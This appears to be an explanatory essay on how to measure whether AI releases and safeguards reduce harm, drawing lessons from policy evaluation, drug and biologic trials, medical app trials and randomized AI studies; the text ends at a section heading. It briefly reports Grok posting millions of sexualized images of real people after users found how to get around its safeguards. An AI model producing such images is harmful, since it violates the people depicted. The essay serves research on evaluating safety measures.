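Governments faced similar problems long before AI developers did. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) lists nine threats to internal validity, meaning other possible explanations for a change that follows a reform. In its main example, Connecticut governor Abraham Ribicoff introduced severe penalties for speeding after a record number of traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff said the crackdown had saved 40 lives. Five of the nine threats are especially relevant to AI releases.

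*History* means outside events that happen between the two measurements. In Connecticut, 1956 might have been a dry year with fewer accidents in the rain. An AI example involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers requests on the social network X. According to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, 2025, and more than 4.4 million from then until January 8. The Times dates the surge in interest to December 31, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok. Anyone who compared the two periods to judge a change in the software would have to allow for the effect of that post.

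*Maturation* means changes within the subjects as time passes. Chatbot users learn what a chatbot will let them do. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that users quickly worked out that Grok would undress people in real photos. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), in *Grok'd*, expects people to try to get around safeguards over time. Comparing the last week of one release with the first week of the next could therefore make the new release look better than it is, because users haven't yet learned its weaknesses.

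*Selection* occurs when the groups being compared contain different kinds of people. For example, X responded to the flood of images by limiting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, as *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports. Subscribers may be more cautious because they have given their payment details, but they may also be the most eager users. If the share of harmful images then fell, the change in users could explain it. X could still call the limit a success, because the limit worked by changing who had access, but X couldn't conclude from the drop that Grok had become better at refusing.

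*Instrumentation* means a change in how someone measures the outcome. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed the record-keeping. Recorded murders hardly changed. AI developers face this problem when they use a model to grade conversations as harmful or harmless and then upgrade that model.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how successive versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same scientific papers. Even when the models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 12%. Changing the prompts moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions was never below 43 points. A developer that upgraded its grader along with its product could see a similar jump in its measured harm rate even if the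 conversations had not changed.

OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across system cards, and it gives a similar warning about its estimates from real use in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Campbell would rather keep an imperfect measure than lose the ability to compare. A developer can often avoid that choice by running both the old and new graders on the same sample of conversations.

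*Regression to the mean* flatters fixes that follow a spike. Suppose a product's weekly harm rate varies randomly around an average of 40, and the developer introduces a fix whenever the rate reaches 55. If each week is independent of the last, the expected rate for the following week is 40 whether or not the fix works. A useless fix would seem to have cut harm by 27%. More generally, if a fraction *r* of any deviation from the average carries over to the next week, then:

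expected rate next week = average + *r* × (this week's rate − average)

With *r* at one half, the expected rate is 47.5, and the useless fix still gets credit for a 14% reduction.

Ribicoff began his crackdown after the worst year on record, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Campbell says that crediting a reform for such a fall is probably "the most recurrent form of self-deception" in research on social reform. He advises officials who need a good result, whether valid or not, to pick the very worst year. X limited Grok's images after a fourteenfold rise. Some decline was likely even without the limit, especially if the craze was going to fade. Developers act when harm is high, so their past fixes will tend to look more effective than they were.

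Campbell suggests that officials wait a year or two after an extreme result before they start a reform. A developer whose chatbot is hurting people shouldn't wait that long, but can act at once and compare the results with the long-run average instead of with that extreme. This comparison requires a long enough record from before the fix, which a three-week-old release doesn't have.

Before-and-after comparisons can still be useful despite these threats. Campbell holds that a rival explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible, and that researchers should check such explanations, for instance against weather records or seat belt sales. In the Connecticut case, he used nine years of data and four comparable states. Deaths fell in those states in 1956 as well, but Connecticut's death rate fell faster over the following years. He concluded that the crackdown had some effect beyond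 regression to the mean.

### Why more releases may not help

Additional releases don't separate the causes if everything changes each time. Even if the causes don't interact, the first release provides one observation and one unknown, the starting rate. Each later release adds one observation but four unknowns: the effects of its new model, safeguards, users and setting. After five releases, the developer has five observations and seventeen unknowns. To separate the effects, it needs releases that have some of these components in common.

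If the developer keeps the old version running alongside the new one, both face the same news and the same attackers in any given week, so the setting no longer differs. If the developer also assigns users to the two versions at random, the two groups should be alike on average, leaving the model and its safeguards as the only differences.

Old and new versions sometimes overlap without anyone planning it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired the model from its own API. But customers who stay with an old model on another company's platform probably differ from those who move on. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, lists among its assumptions that the treated and untreated groups must include similar cases. Hosts may also add their own filters, as Microsoft does by default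 for OpenAI's models on Azure.

Gradual rollouts can create overlap too. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make its coding assistant less capable. Campbell warned that gradual reforms cannot be distinguished from background trends, but he was discussing cases with no comparison group. A gradual rollout helps measure a change's effect if the developer compares people who have the change with similar people who are still waiting for it. If the developer tracks only the overall harm rate, a gradual rollout makes the effect harder to see.

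*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, rates changing a model and its prompt together as riskier than changing either alone. It requires testers to isolate each change before testing the combination.

Anthropic had to separate the effects of three changes to its coding assistant after releasing them. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running more tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's *A postmortem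 of three recent issues* describes a similar problem from August 2025, when three separate bugs were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in users' feedback.

When a developer makes its changes in live use, their order determines how much harm users face along the way. In the earlier example, introducing the new safeguards before the new model would produce rates of 40, 30 and 20, so the rate would never rise above its starting level. Introducing the model first would raise it to 60. But the safer order would show the safeguards preventing only 10 harms. A developer that took this as their full value might later remove them from the new model, and the rate would triple. A factorial rollout, which gives different users different combinations at the same time, would reveal the interaction, but it would expose some users to the new model without the safeguards.

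Estimating a release's effect requires a defensible assumption that something stayed constant. Suppose a developer's harm rate falls from 40 to 20 after a release, while the rate for a product it didn't change falls from 50 to 40 over the same weeks. The developer might assume that without the release both products would have followed the same trend. If that means both rates would have fallen by the same amount, the first product's rate would have reached 30, and the release accounts for the remaining drop of 10. If it means both would have fallen by the same percentage, a fifth, the first product's rate would have reached 32, and the release accounts for 12.

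*Choosing an analytic approach* notes that nobody can test the assumption of parallel trends directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the change. The developer can check whether the two products' harm rates moved together before the release, and the assumption is more believable if they did. The developer also has to assume that the release didn't affect the unchanged product. If attackers blocked by the new release switch to the older product, they raise its harm rate, and the comparison overstates the release's benefit.

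## Drug trials and other tests of treatments that change

The tablets in a drug's last trial contain the same molecule as those in its first, so evidence about the drug can build up over years. A series of AI releases lacks this constancy. Some medical treatments also change, including vaccines, drugs made in living cells, and phone apps, and researchers and regulators have had to decide when evidence about an old version still applies to a new one. A *bridging rule* is a reason, accepted in advance, for applying the old evidence to the new version.

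### The four phases

A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people before approval, and a fourth phase comes afterward. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives these figures:

| Phase | What it asks | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
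| II | Is there early evidence that it works, and is it safe enough to continue? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | Does it benefit a specific population, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
| IV | How safe is it after approval? | Several thousand | | |

By these figures, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I get through phase III.

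The compound stays the same throughout, but phase I researchers vary the dose to learn what people can tolerate. Phase II tests the drug for what eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, a US regulation, calls "a particular indication", meaning the disease or condition the drug is meant to treat. By phase III, a written protocol fixes the dose, who may take part, what the researchers will measure, and how they will analyze it. But phase III patients may be sicker than phase II patients or take other medicines, and researchers may replace a quick measure, such as whether a tumor shrinks, with a slower one, such as survival.

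A phase II result bears on phase III because both trials estimate the effect of the same molecule, at about the same dose, on people with the same disease. Human biology doesn't change noticeably between the trials. The main gain from phase III is precision, since a trial with nine times as many patients has a third of the random error. Yet most drugs that enter phase III go no further. Companies drop some for commercial reasons, and others had looked good in phase II partly by luck. Inference from phase II to phase III is therefore uncertain even when the drug stays the same.

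Successive AI releases are different treatments. A harm rate measured on September's model may not hold for November's, and adding users can't fix this because a larger sample reduces only random error. The September result still has some value, since successive models often share training methods and data. But the developer has no equivalent of a drug's shared molecule for judging how similar the models are.

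Phase IV monitoring, which follows approval, also depends on the compound staying the same. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If a phase III trial gives it to 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that none of them will develop liver failure (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). If a million patients take the drug after approval, there would be about a hundred cases, all from the same compound. A chatbot can reach a million people much faster, but at OpenAI's pace in the autumn of 2026, a harm that takes six months to develop would do so over nine or ten launches.

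### When a biologic's manufacture changes

Biologics, such as antibodies against cancer, are medicines made in living cells. Manufacturers often change the process, for instance to increase output, and a small change can alter the protein. Repeating the clinical trials each time would be slow and expensive. *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* notes that regulators have long preferred to check whether the old and new products are comparable.

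The international standard for changes to how a biological medicine is made is ICH Q5E, which the FDA published as *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005). The manufacturer first works out what the change might affect and sets criteria for similarity. It then uses laboratory tests to compare the product made before the change with the product made after it. The two must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any remaining differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective. If laboratory tests can establish this, the manufacturer doesn't need new studies in people. If they can't, or if a difference might matter, it should consider a bridging study in animals or people.

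Routine quality tests are generally not enough for this comparison, because manufacturers choose them to confirm that each batch is normal, not to describe the product fully. An AI developer's standard benchmarks have a similar limitation. Under the guideline, a product that has become significantly better may also not count as comparable. Most AI launches would fail this test, since developers usually launch a new model because it is more capable.

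Failures of the rule can seriously harm patients. *Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* cites erythropoietin, a hormone treatment for anemia. A change to its formulation caused more cases of pure red cell aplasia, in which the body stops making red blood cells.

The breast cancer antibody trastuzumab, sold as Herceptin, changed less noticeably. *Influence of pneumatic transportation on the stability of monoclonal antibodies* describes two trials meant to show that copies of the drug were equivalent to the original. Both missed their preset margins, and the results could not rule out that the copies were better. In the meantime, the sugars attached to the original antibody had shifted, which can weaken its ability to recruit immune cells against a tumor. According to *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, the companies developing the copies discovered this drift, which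 routine surveillance had missed, and its effect on patients is still unclear. A developer that compares a new model with an older one still in service runs the same risk, because the older one may have changed too.

Such cases seem uncommon. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment* counts only two reports of unwanted drift among cancer antibodies. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* notes that many manufacturing changes to two other antibodies, Remicade and Humira, did not alter their quality. The rule has a good record where laboratory tests measure what matters to patients.

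Small changes to a drug can also add up. If ten successive changes each make a product 3% weaker, it ends up 26% weaker, even though each version looked acceptable when compared with the one before. FDA's guideline therefore asks manufacturers to consider the whole series. *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* describes how the makers of a copy of the antibody omalizumab guarded against this. They compared the changed product in the laboratory with both its predecessor and the original brand, then ran a randomized study of the changed product and the original in 114 healthy men. An AI developer could likewise compare each release with both the release before it and one preserved old version.

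### Influenza vaccines and platform trials

Flu viruses keep evolving, so manufacturers regularly update the strains in their vaccines. A new efficacy trial each year would finish after the season it was meant for. Regulators accept the update without one because the manufacturing process and dose stay the same, and because earlier research links antibody levels to protection. The antibody level is a *surrogate*, a quick measure used in place of the outcome that matters. It is imperfect, and protection can fall sharply when the circulating viruses differ from those in the vaccine, so researchers estimate the vaccine's effectiveness again each season by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people over the same weeks.

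This resembles updating a classifier against new jailbreaks, since attackers also adapt to whatever stops them. The developer could keep the classifier's design and training procedure and change only the examples it learns from, but it would still need a surrogate. The share of test jailbreaks that the classifier blocks could serve as one if, over many past updates, a higher share had gone together with less harm in real use. To establish that link, the developer would need the same estimates of real-world harm that it finds hard to get.

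Platform trials test several drugs against a shared control group, and drugs enter and leave while the trial continues. Sharing controls reduces the number of patients needed, but researchers may be tempted to compare a new drug with people who enrolled before it arrived. Suppose 30% of control patients die in the spring and 20% in the autumn, because ordinary care has improved. A new drug enters in the autumn, and 20% of the patients who take it die. If the researchers pool equal numbers of spring and autumn controls, the control death rate is 25%, and the drug seems to prevent one death in five, even though patients taking it die at the same rate as the autumn controls.

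Ordinary care changed in this way during RECOVERY, a British platform trial of COVID-19 treatments. In June 2020 its results showed that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives, and hospitals then began giving the drug routinely. Control patients who enrolled later therefore received better care than those who enrolled earlier. The safe rule is to use concurrent controls, who are patients randomly assigned to the control group during the period when they could have been assigned the new drug instead. Researchers can also include earlier control patients and adjust for the trend over time, but the result then depends on modeling that trend correctly.

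### Locking an app for the length of a trial

Medical software is more like a chatbot than any drug is. Its makers fix bugs and add features, and they depend on other companies' systems, which change on their own schedules.

Giuliani, Lopez-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and conducting interventional trials with passive-sensing applications on patient-owned smartphones*, call it a core tenet of clinical research that the thing being tested must not change during the trial. Their own trial could not keep to this because its apps depended on phone software and services that the team did not control. The trial followed survivors of head and neck cancer for two years, using apps on the patients' own phones to monitor quality of life. During the trial, Google discontinued the service that supplied step counts, so the team had to write its own software to collect them. New versions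 of Android also restricted the apps' permissions. Of the 248 patients who received the apps, 98 had less than 30% of the expected sensor data on at least one measure or otherwise fell into the lowest category of data availability.

Published trials rarely mention such changes. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (Tønning, Kessing and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 trials with 3,312 patients and found that only one reported any information about technical updates. It also cites an Australian study in which publicly funded trials took a median of 7.1 years from funding to the main publication.

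Even when an app stays the same, researchers may not know what each patient received. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* (Lopez-Alcalde, Wieland and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had run trials of health apps. Of the 75 who answered the question, 31 said it was harder than in other trials to determine which parts of the treatment participants had used or received. Only 5% of the researchers contacted completed the survey, so this share may not be typical, but chatbots present the same difficulty because no two users have the same conversation.

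*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) argues that researchers shouldn't lock apps and websites that help people change their behavior, for example to exercise more or recover from depression. By the time a long trial ends, the locked app may no longer suit current phones or users' expectations. The trial also reveals defects that pilot tests missed, and a team that leaves them in place spends years testing an app that it already knows how to improve.

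This leaves researchers with three poor choices. They can keep the treatment locked and study something increasingly irrelevant, change it without reporting the changes and mislead other researchers, or report the changes and be asked what they are testing.

### Testing a principle while the versions change

Mohr and colleagues answer that the trial should test a principle, and that the app is only one way of putting it into practice. Before the trial starts, the researchers write a *principle statement* that names the strategies the app uses, any features essential to them, and the outcome the strategies should improve. Everything in the statement stays fixed, but the researchers may change the rest of the app if they record what they changed and why.

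One of their examples is MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app. Its principle might be that goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, delivered through logging and charts, help people lose weight and become more active. Letting users scan a barcode instead of typing in a food would be an acceptable change, because it only makes logging easier. Adding social networking probably wouldn't be, because friends can offer advice and hold each other accountable. If users then lost more weight, the researchers couldn't tell whether logging or support from friends had caused it.

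The proposal treats each version as a *moderator*, which is something that makes a treatment's effect larger or smaller. Mohr and colleagues sketch a series of small trials, each of which randomly assigns people to the current version or to a control group. In simplified notation, the average benefit of version *t* is:

benefit = *β* × *v*ₜ × *u*

Here *β* is the effect of the best possible version with full use. *v*ₜ is how close version *t* comes to that best version, and *u* is how much people use version *t*, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

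The trial data alone can't separate a principle from its execution, as the formula does. With the same usage, a benefit of 5 could mean that *β* is 10 and the version is half as good as possible, or that *β* is 20 and the version is a quarter as good as possible. The trials can estimate each version's effect, but estimating *β* requires an assumption about how good at least one version was. Usage is another difficulty, because people who use an app more may be more motivated to begin with. Mohr and colleagues offer the model as an illustration that would need refining.

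The method can produce a result that remains useful after the app is gone. Someone who builds a different app five years later can use a finding that feedback helps people exercise, but may not be able to use a finding about version 2.1. The people in the trial also benefit from improvements, and other researchers can see what changed.

Testing a principle gives up certainty about any particular version. Suppose 300 people use a version that raises their activity by 10 points, and then 100 people use a new version that lowers it by 6. The average effect across all 400 people is a gain of 6 points, so the principle seems to work even though the version now in use does harm. A loosely worded principle makes this worse because it permits more changes and provides less information about each. Mohr and colleagues also warn that a series of individually harmless changes can undermine a trial, and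 they recommend comparing each proposed version with the first one as well as the latest. They expect most changes to be minor and infrequent, unlike replacing a chatbot's model.

The approach suits AI safeguards better than whole releases. A developer might state the principle that a monitor that can read a model's reasoning and pause its work reduces unauthorized actions. It could then withhold the monitor from a random share of low-risk tasks on each new model. If the monitor helped on four models in a row, the developer would have some reason to expect it to help on the fifth. The comparisons would also show whether the monitor's effect was shrinking with each new model.

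### What a record of versions can support

*Software Changes and Technical Failures in Clinical Trials of Digital Interventions* (Hwang, Huh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what happened when software changed or failed during trials of digital treatments that patients used alongside medication. In the cases it selected, the review usually found evidence that an event had occurred and that someone had dealt with it, but not that it had affected the comparison between treatment and control.

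In a trial of a digital treatment called Spark, 41 participants received version 2.1 and 39 received version 2.2, which had new content, rewards and notifications. The researchers had planned to combine the two groups and included a term for the version in their statistical model. The accessible report gives no separate treatment effect for either version. Hwang and colleagues point out that such a term doesn't create a randomized comparison between versions. The version people received depended on when they joined, so a difference between the two groups could reflect changes in recruitment or in other care.

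One suggested method is to compare each version with the controls from its own period, then check whether the treatment effect differs between periods. This removes trends that affect both groups equally, but it requires many more participants. Suppose a trial estimates its overall effect with a standard error of *s*, and half the participants joined in each period. The standard error is then √2 × *s* for each period's effect and 2*s* for the difference between them. To measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect, the trial would need four times as many participants. Even if the researchers found that the effect had changed between periods, they couldn't be sure that the new version was the reason.

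Software changes can also distort the measured outcome. In Quitting Matters, a trial of two apps for people trying to stop smoking, an upgrade lost 32% of device interactions. App use was one of the trial's primary outcomes. The two apps also recorded their data through different systems, so equal use could have produced unequal counts. An AI developer that changes its logging in only one branch of an experiment could have the same problem.

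Hwang and colleagues are particularly careful about repairs. Japan's medical regulator recorded malfunctions among 24.2% of the participants who received CureApp, another program to help people stop smoking, and 14.8% of those with a control app. It judged that none had affected anyone's health, but the public records don't show how much treatment people missed or whether outcome data were lost. Restoring a connection doesn't recover the sessions a patient missed while it was down.

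### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a bridging rule for medical devices that use AI, based on a predetermined change control plan. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, on condition that the retrained program misses no more strokes than the old one on a reserved set of images.

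Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Hwang and colleagues, who searched official documents up to September 2026, stress that the guidance covers only applications to market certain AI-enabled software functions. Separate regulations govern changes to a device during a trial. South Korea's regulator issued its own guidance on change plans for AI-enabled medical devices in June 2026.

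A change control plan requires the manufacturer to decide what result would be acceptable before seeing it. AI developers could adopt this practice without a law requiring it. But passing the planned tests doesn't establish that patients are better off, and a plan covers only the changes the manufacturer foresaw. A developer that patches a jailbreak hours after learning of it could specify the procedure in advance, but not the patch itself.

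### Rules for a model with no single use

Concurrent controls are the easiest of these rules to apply to general-purpose models, because they require only that some people go without the treatment during the same period. But they don't justify applying the result to the next version. For that, the developer needs one of the other rules, which rely on features of medical treatments that general-purpose models lack.

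People use the same chatbot to write software, draft letters and talk about grief, and a change that makes it safer for one purpose can make it more dangerous for another. Q5E advises drug manufacturers to consider separately what a difference might do in each group of patients. An AI developer would have to consider each of thousands of uses separately, including some that its customers haven't thought of yet.

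An AI model also has no fixed dose. One person asks a question a week, another talks to the chatbot for four hours every night, and a company leaves an agent running for days. A harm that depends on long exposure may not appear in a test of single answers. The developer can limit use but usually lets users decide how much they want, and a new model may lead them to want more.

The lack of a single outcome also makes the statistics harder. A phase III trial normally has one or a few primary outcomes, chosen in advance. A developer may want to watch for fraud, self-harm, cyberattacks, dependence and much else. If it tracks twenty independent outcomes and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. It can require stronger evidence for each outcome, but it will then miss more real changes.

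Comparability testing therefore suits changes that should not affect a model's behavior, such as moving it to different hardware. The developer can set tolerances beforehand and compare the outputs with those of a preserved version. The tests may still miss something, as Anthropic found when an instruction telling its model to be brief passed weeks of internal testing. A newly trained model is a different product, and no laboratory test yet predicts its effects on users as reliably as protein tests predict those of a biologic.

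The rules work better for a narrow safeguard, such as a phishing classifier. The classifier has something like an indication (blocking requests for phishing emails), a dose (if it checks every message once), and an outcome (the number of phishing emails people obtain). A developer could write a change control plan for it, retrain it on new examples, and test the same principle each time. The plan would also have to cover replacement of the underlying model. The classifier may catch less on the new model even after retraining, so the developer would need a new randomized comparison before relying on the old result.

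## Randomized experiments on a single model version

A developer that wants to know whether a phishing classifier works on its current model can switch it on for a random half of its users and leave it off for the rest during the same month. If *m* is the model, *u* the mix of users and *t* the setting in that month, the difference in harm rates between the two halves estimates

*H*(*m*, new, *u*, *t*) − *H*(*m*, old, *u*, *t*)

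The two groups of users differ only in their safeguards, because both are observed at the same time and random assignment makes them alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

Some differences remain by chance, but they shrink as the groups grow. If 10% of users are vulnerable, their share will typically be off by about two percentage points in a random group of 200, and by about a tenth of a point in a group of 100,000.

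An experiment needs large groups to detect a change in a rare harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 harms per 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 118,000 conversations in each group, assuming the conversations are independent. Detecting a fall from 40 to 36 takes about 3.7 million in each group. Large developers have enough users for this. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on 1% of them would have covered five million people.

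Random assignment doesn't establish that a result will hold for another model, mix of users or setting. Three trials of AI's effects on people show what randomization achieves and how soon its results can go out of date.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks without human guidance. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not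 known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. A difference of one person is well within chance, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

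They later pooled the results of the five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered outcome. But other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

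The treatment also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the final week. Random assignment still protects the comparison between the groups, but the result is the effect of access to a changing set of models, and GPT-5's contribution can't be separated from the rest. The models also ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help beginners, which may be more than the public products would have.

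### Chatbot use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

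The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long each person spent chatting. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

The first version's adjustment for usage is a problem because the assigned condition affected how long people chatted. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Suppose the engaging voice encourages lonely people to talk longer. A text user and a voice user who both talk for six minutes may then differ in how lonely they were at the start, even though the full groups were alike. Comparing people with equal usage can therefore bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

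The revised abstract also reports worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more. The trial did not randomize how much people used it, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. MIT Media Lab says the trial was designed to gain causal insights into platform features and types of usage, but the trial can provide them only for the features and types of conversation it randomized.

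The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare one way of using ChatGPT with another but couldn't estimate the effect of using ChatGPT compared with using no chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the conditions over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

A later trial compared a supportive chatbot with a human peer, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. 404 Media reports that only texting with a human stranger had a significant effect on loneliness.

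### Software developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomized tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers couldn't explain the result.

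The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward believed it had shortened them by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to run a trial instead of asking users whether a change helped. Becker and colleagues noted that future models might speed up the same programmers.

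METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

By then, more programmers were refusing to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that probably benefited most from AI.

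Suppose AI shortens half of a programmer's tasks by 10% and the other half by 50%, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving across all tasks is 30%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks that AI would shorten by 50%, the trial measures a saving of about 23%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the programmer's work as a whole.

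METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so two possible causes of the reluctance changed together. METR concludes from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. This seems plausible, but offering a random group the old rate would have been the surest way to check.

At least one participant had already withheld tasks in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, the participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later.

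Other problems arose after randomization, and these can bias the comparison itself. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. METR believes its new estimates are a poor guide to AI's real effect on these programmers and that the true speedup is probably larger.

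Even without these problems, the two trials couldn't show how much better the tools had become. Each trial randomized AI access within its own period, but nobody randomly assigned programmers to early or late 2025. The pay and the tasks also changed between the trials, and the programmers' skill with AI may have changed too. Although each result came from a randomized trial, the difference between them is another before-and-after comparison.

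### How long the results last

Newer models were available by the time each result came out:

| Trial | Main models or tools | Published | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | March 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; later GPT-5 | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
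| METR's follow-up | AI tools of late 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 |

Hong and colleagues' trial is still good evidence about what mid-2025 models did for beginners, even after newer models appear, and it can serve as a baseline for later trials. But it would be a mistake to treat their 5.2% as an estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra. They advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate even for the most advanced models of the time, partly because beginners will get better at using AI.

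The control condition can also go out of date. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, because ordinary internet use already included some AI. METR's control condition required programmers to work without AI, which many of them no longer did. If a trial in 2027 repeated either design exactly, its control group would resemble ordinary life much less than the original did.

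Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accept that trials with people take months while models change from week to week. They propose using older trials to predict the results for newer models. Researchers would measure the *uplift* for each model, meaning how well people perform a harmful task with the model divided by how well they perform it without the model. They would then fit an equation that predicts uplift from the models' benchmark scores:

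uplift ≈ *β*₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + *β*₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

A developer could apply the equation to a new version within a day, and save human trials for spot checks and for versions with a worrying predicted uplift. But each trial gives only one uplift value per model or set of models tested, so fitting an equation with five benchmarks would require many comparable trials. The equation would also have to extrapolate to the models that matter most, because they will score higher than any in the data. The link between benchmarks and real performance may be weak too. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, but found at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. The proposal would be more useful for minor updates than for a model with new abilities.

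If only the mix of users or tasks has changed, researchers can sometimes reweight an old result to fit the new mix. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experimenters at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Netflix and Microsoft, explains where this fails. A two-week test of a coding agent might cover only routine debugging, while customers later use the agent to move whole programs to a new system. No amount of debugging data can show how well the agent does that. They still think companies should keep records of their experiments, and they include the model version among the circumstances that affect whether an old result applies.

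### What companies learn from A/B tests

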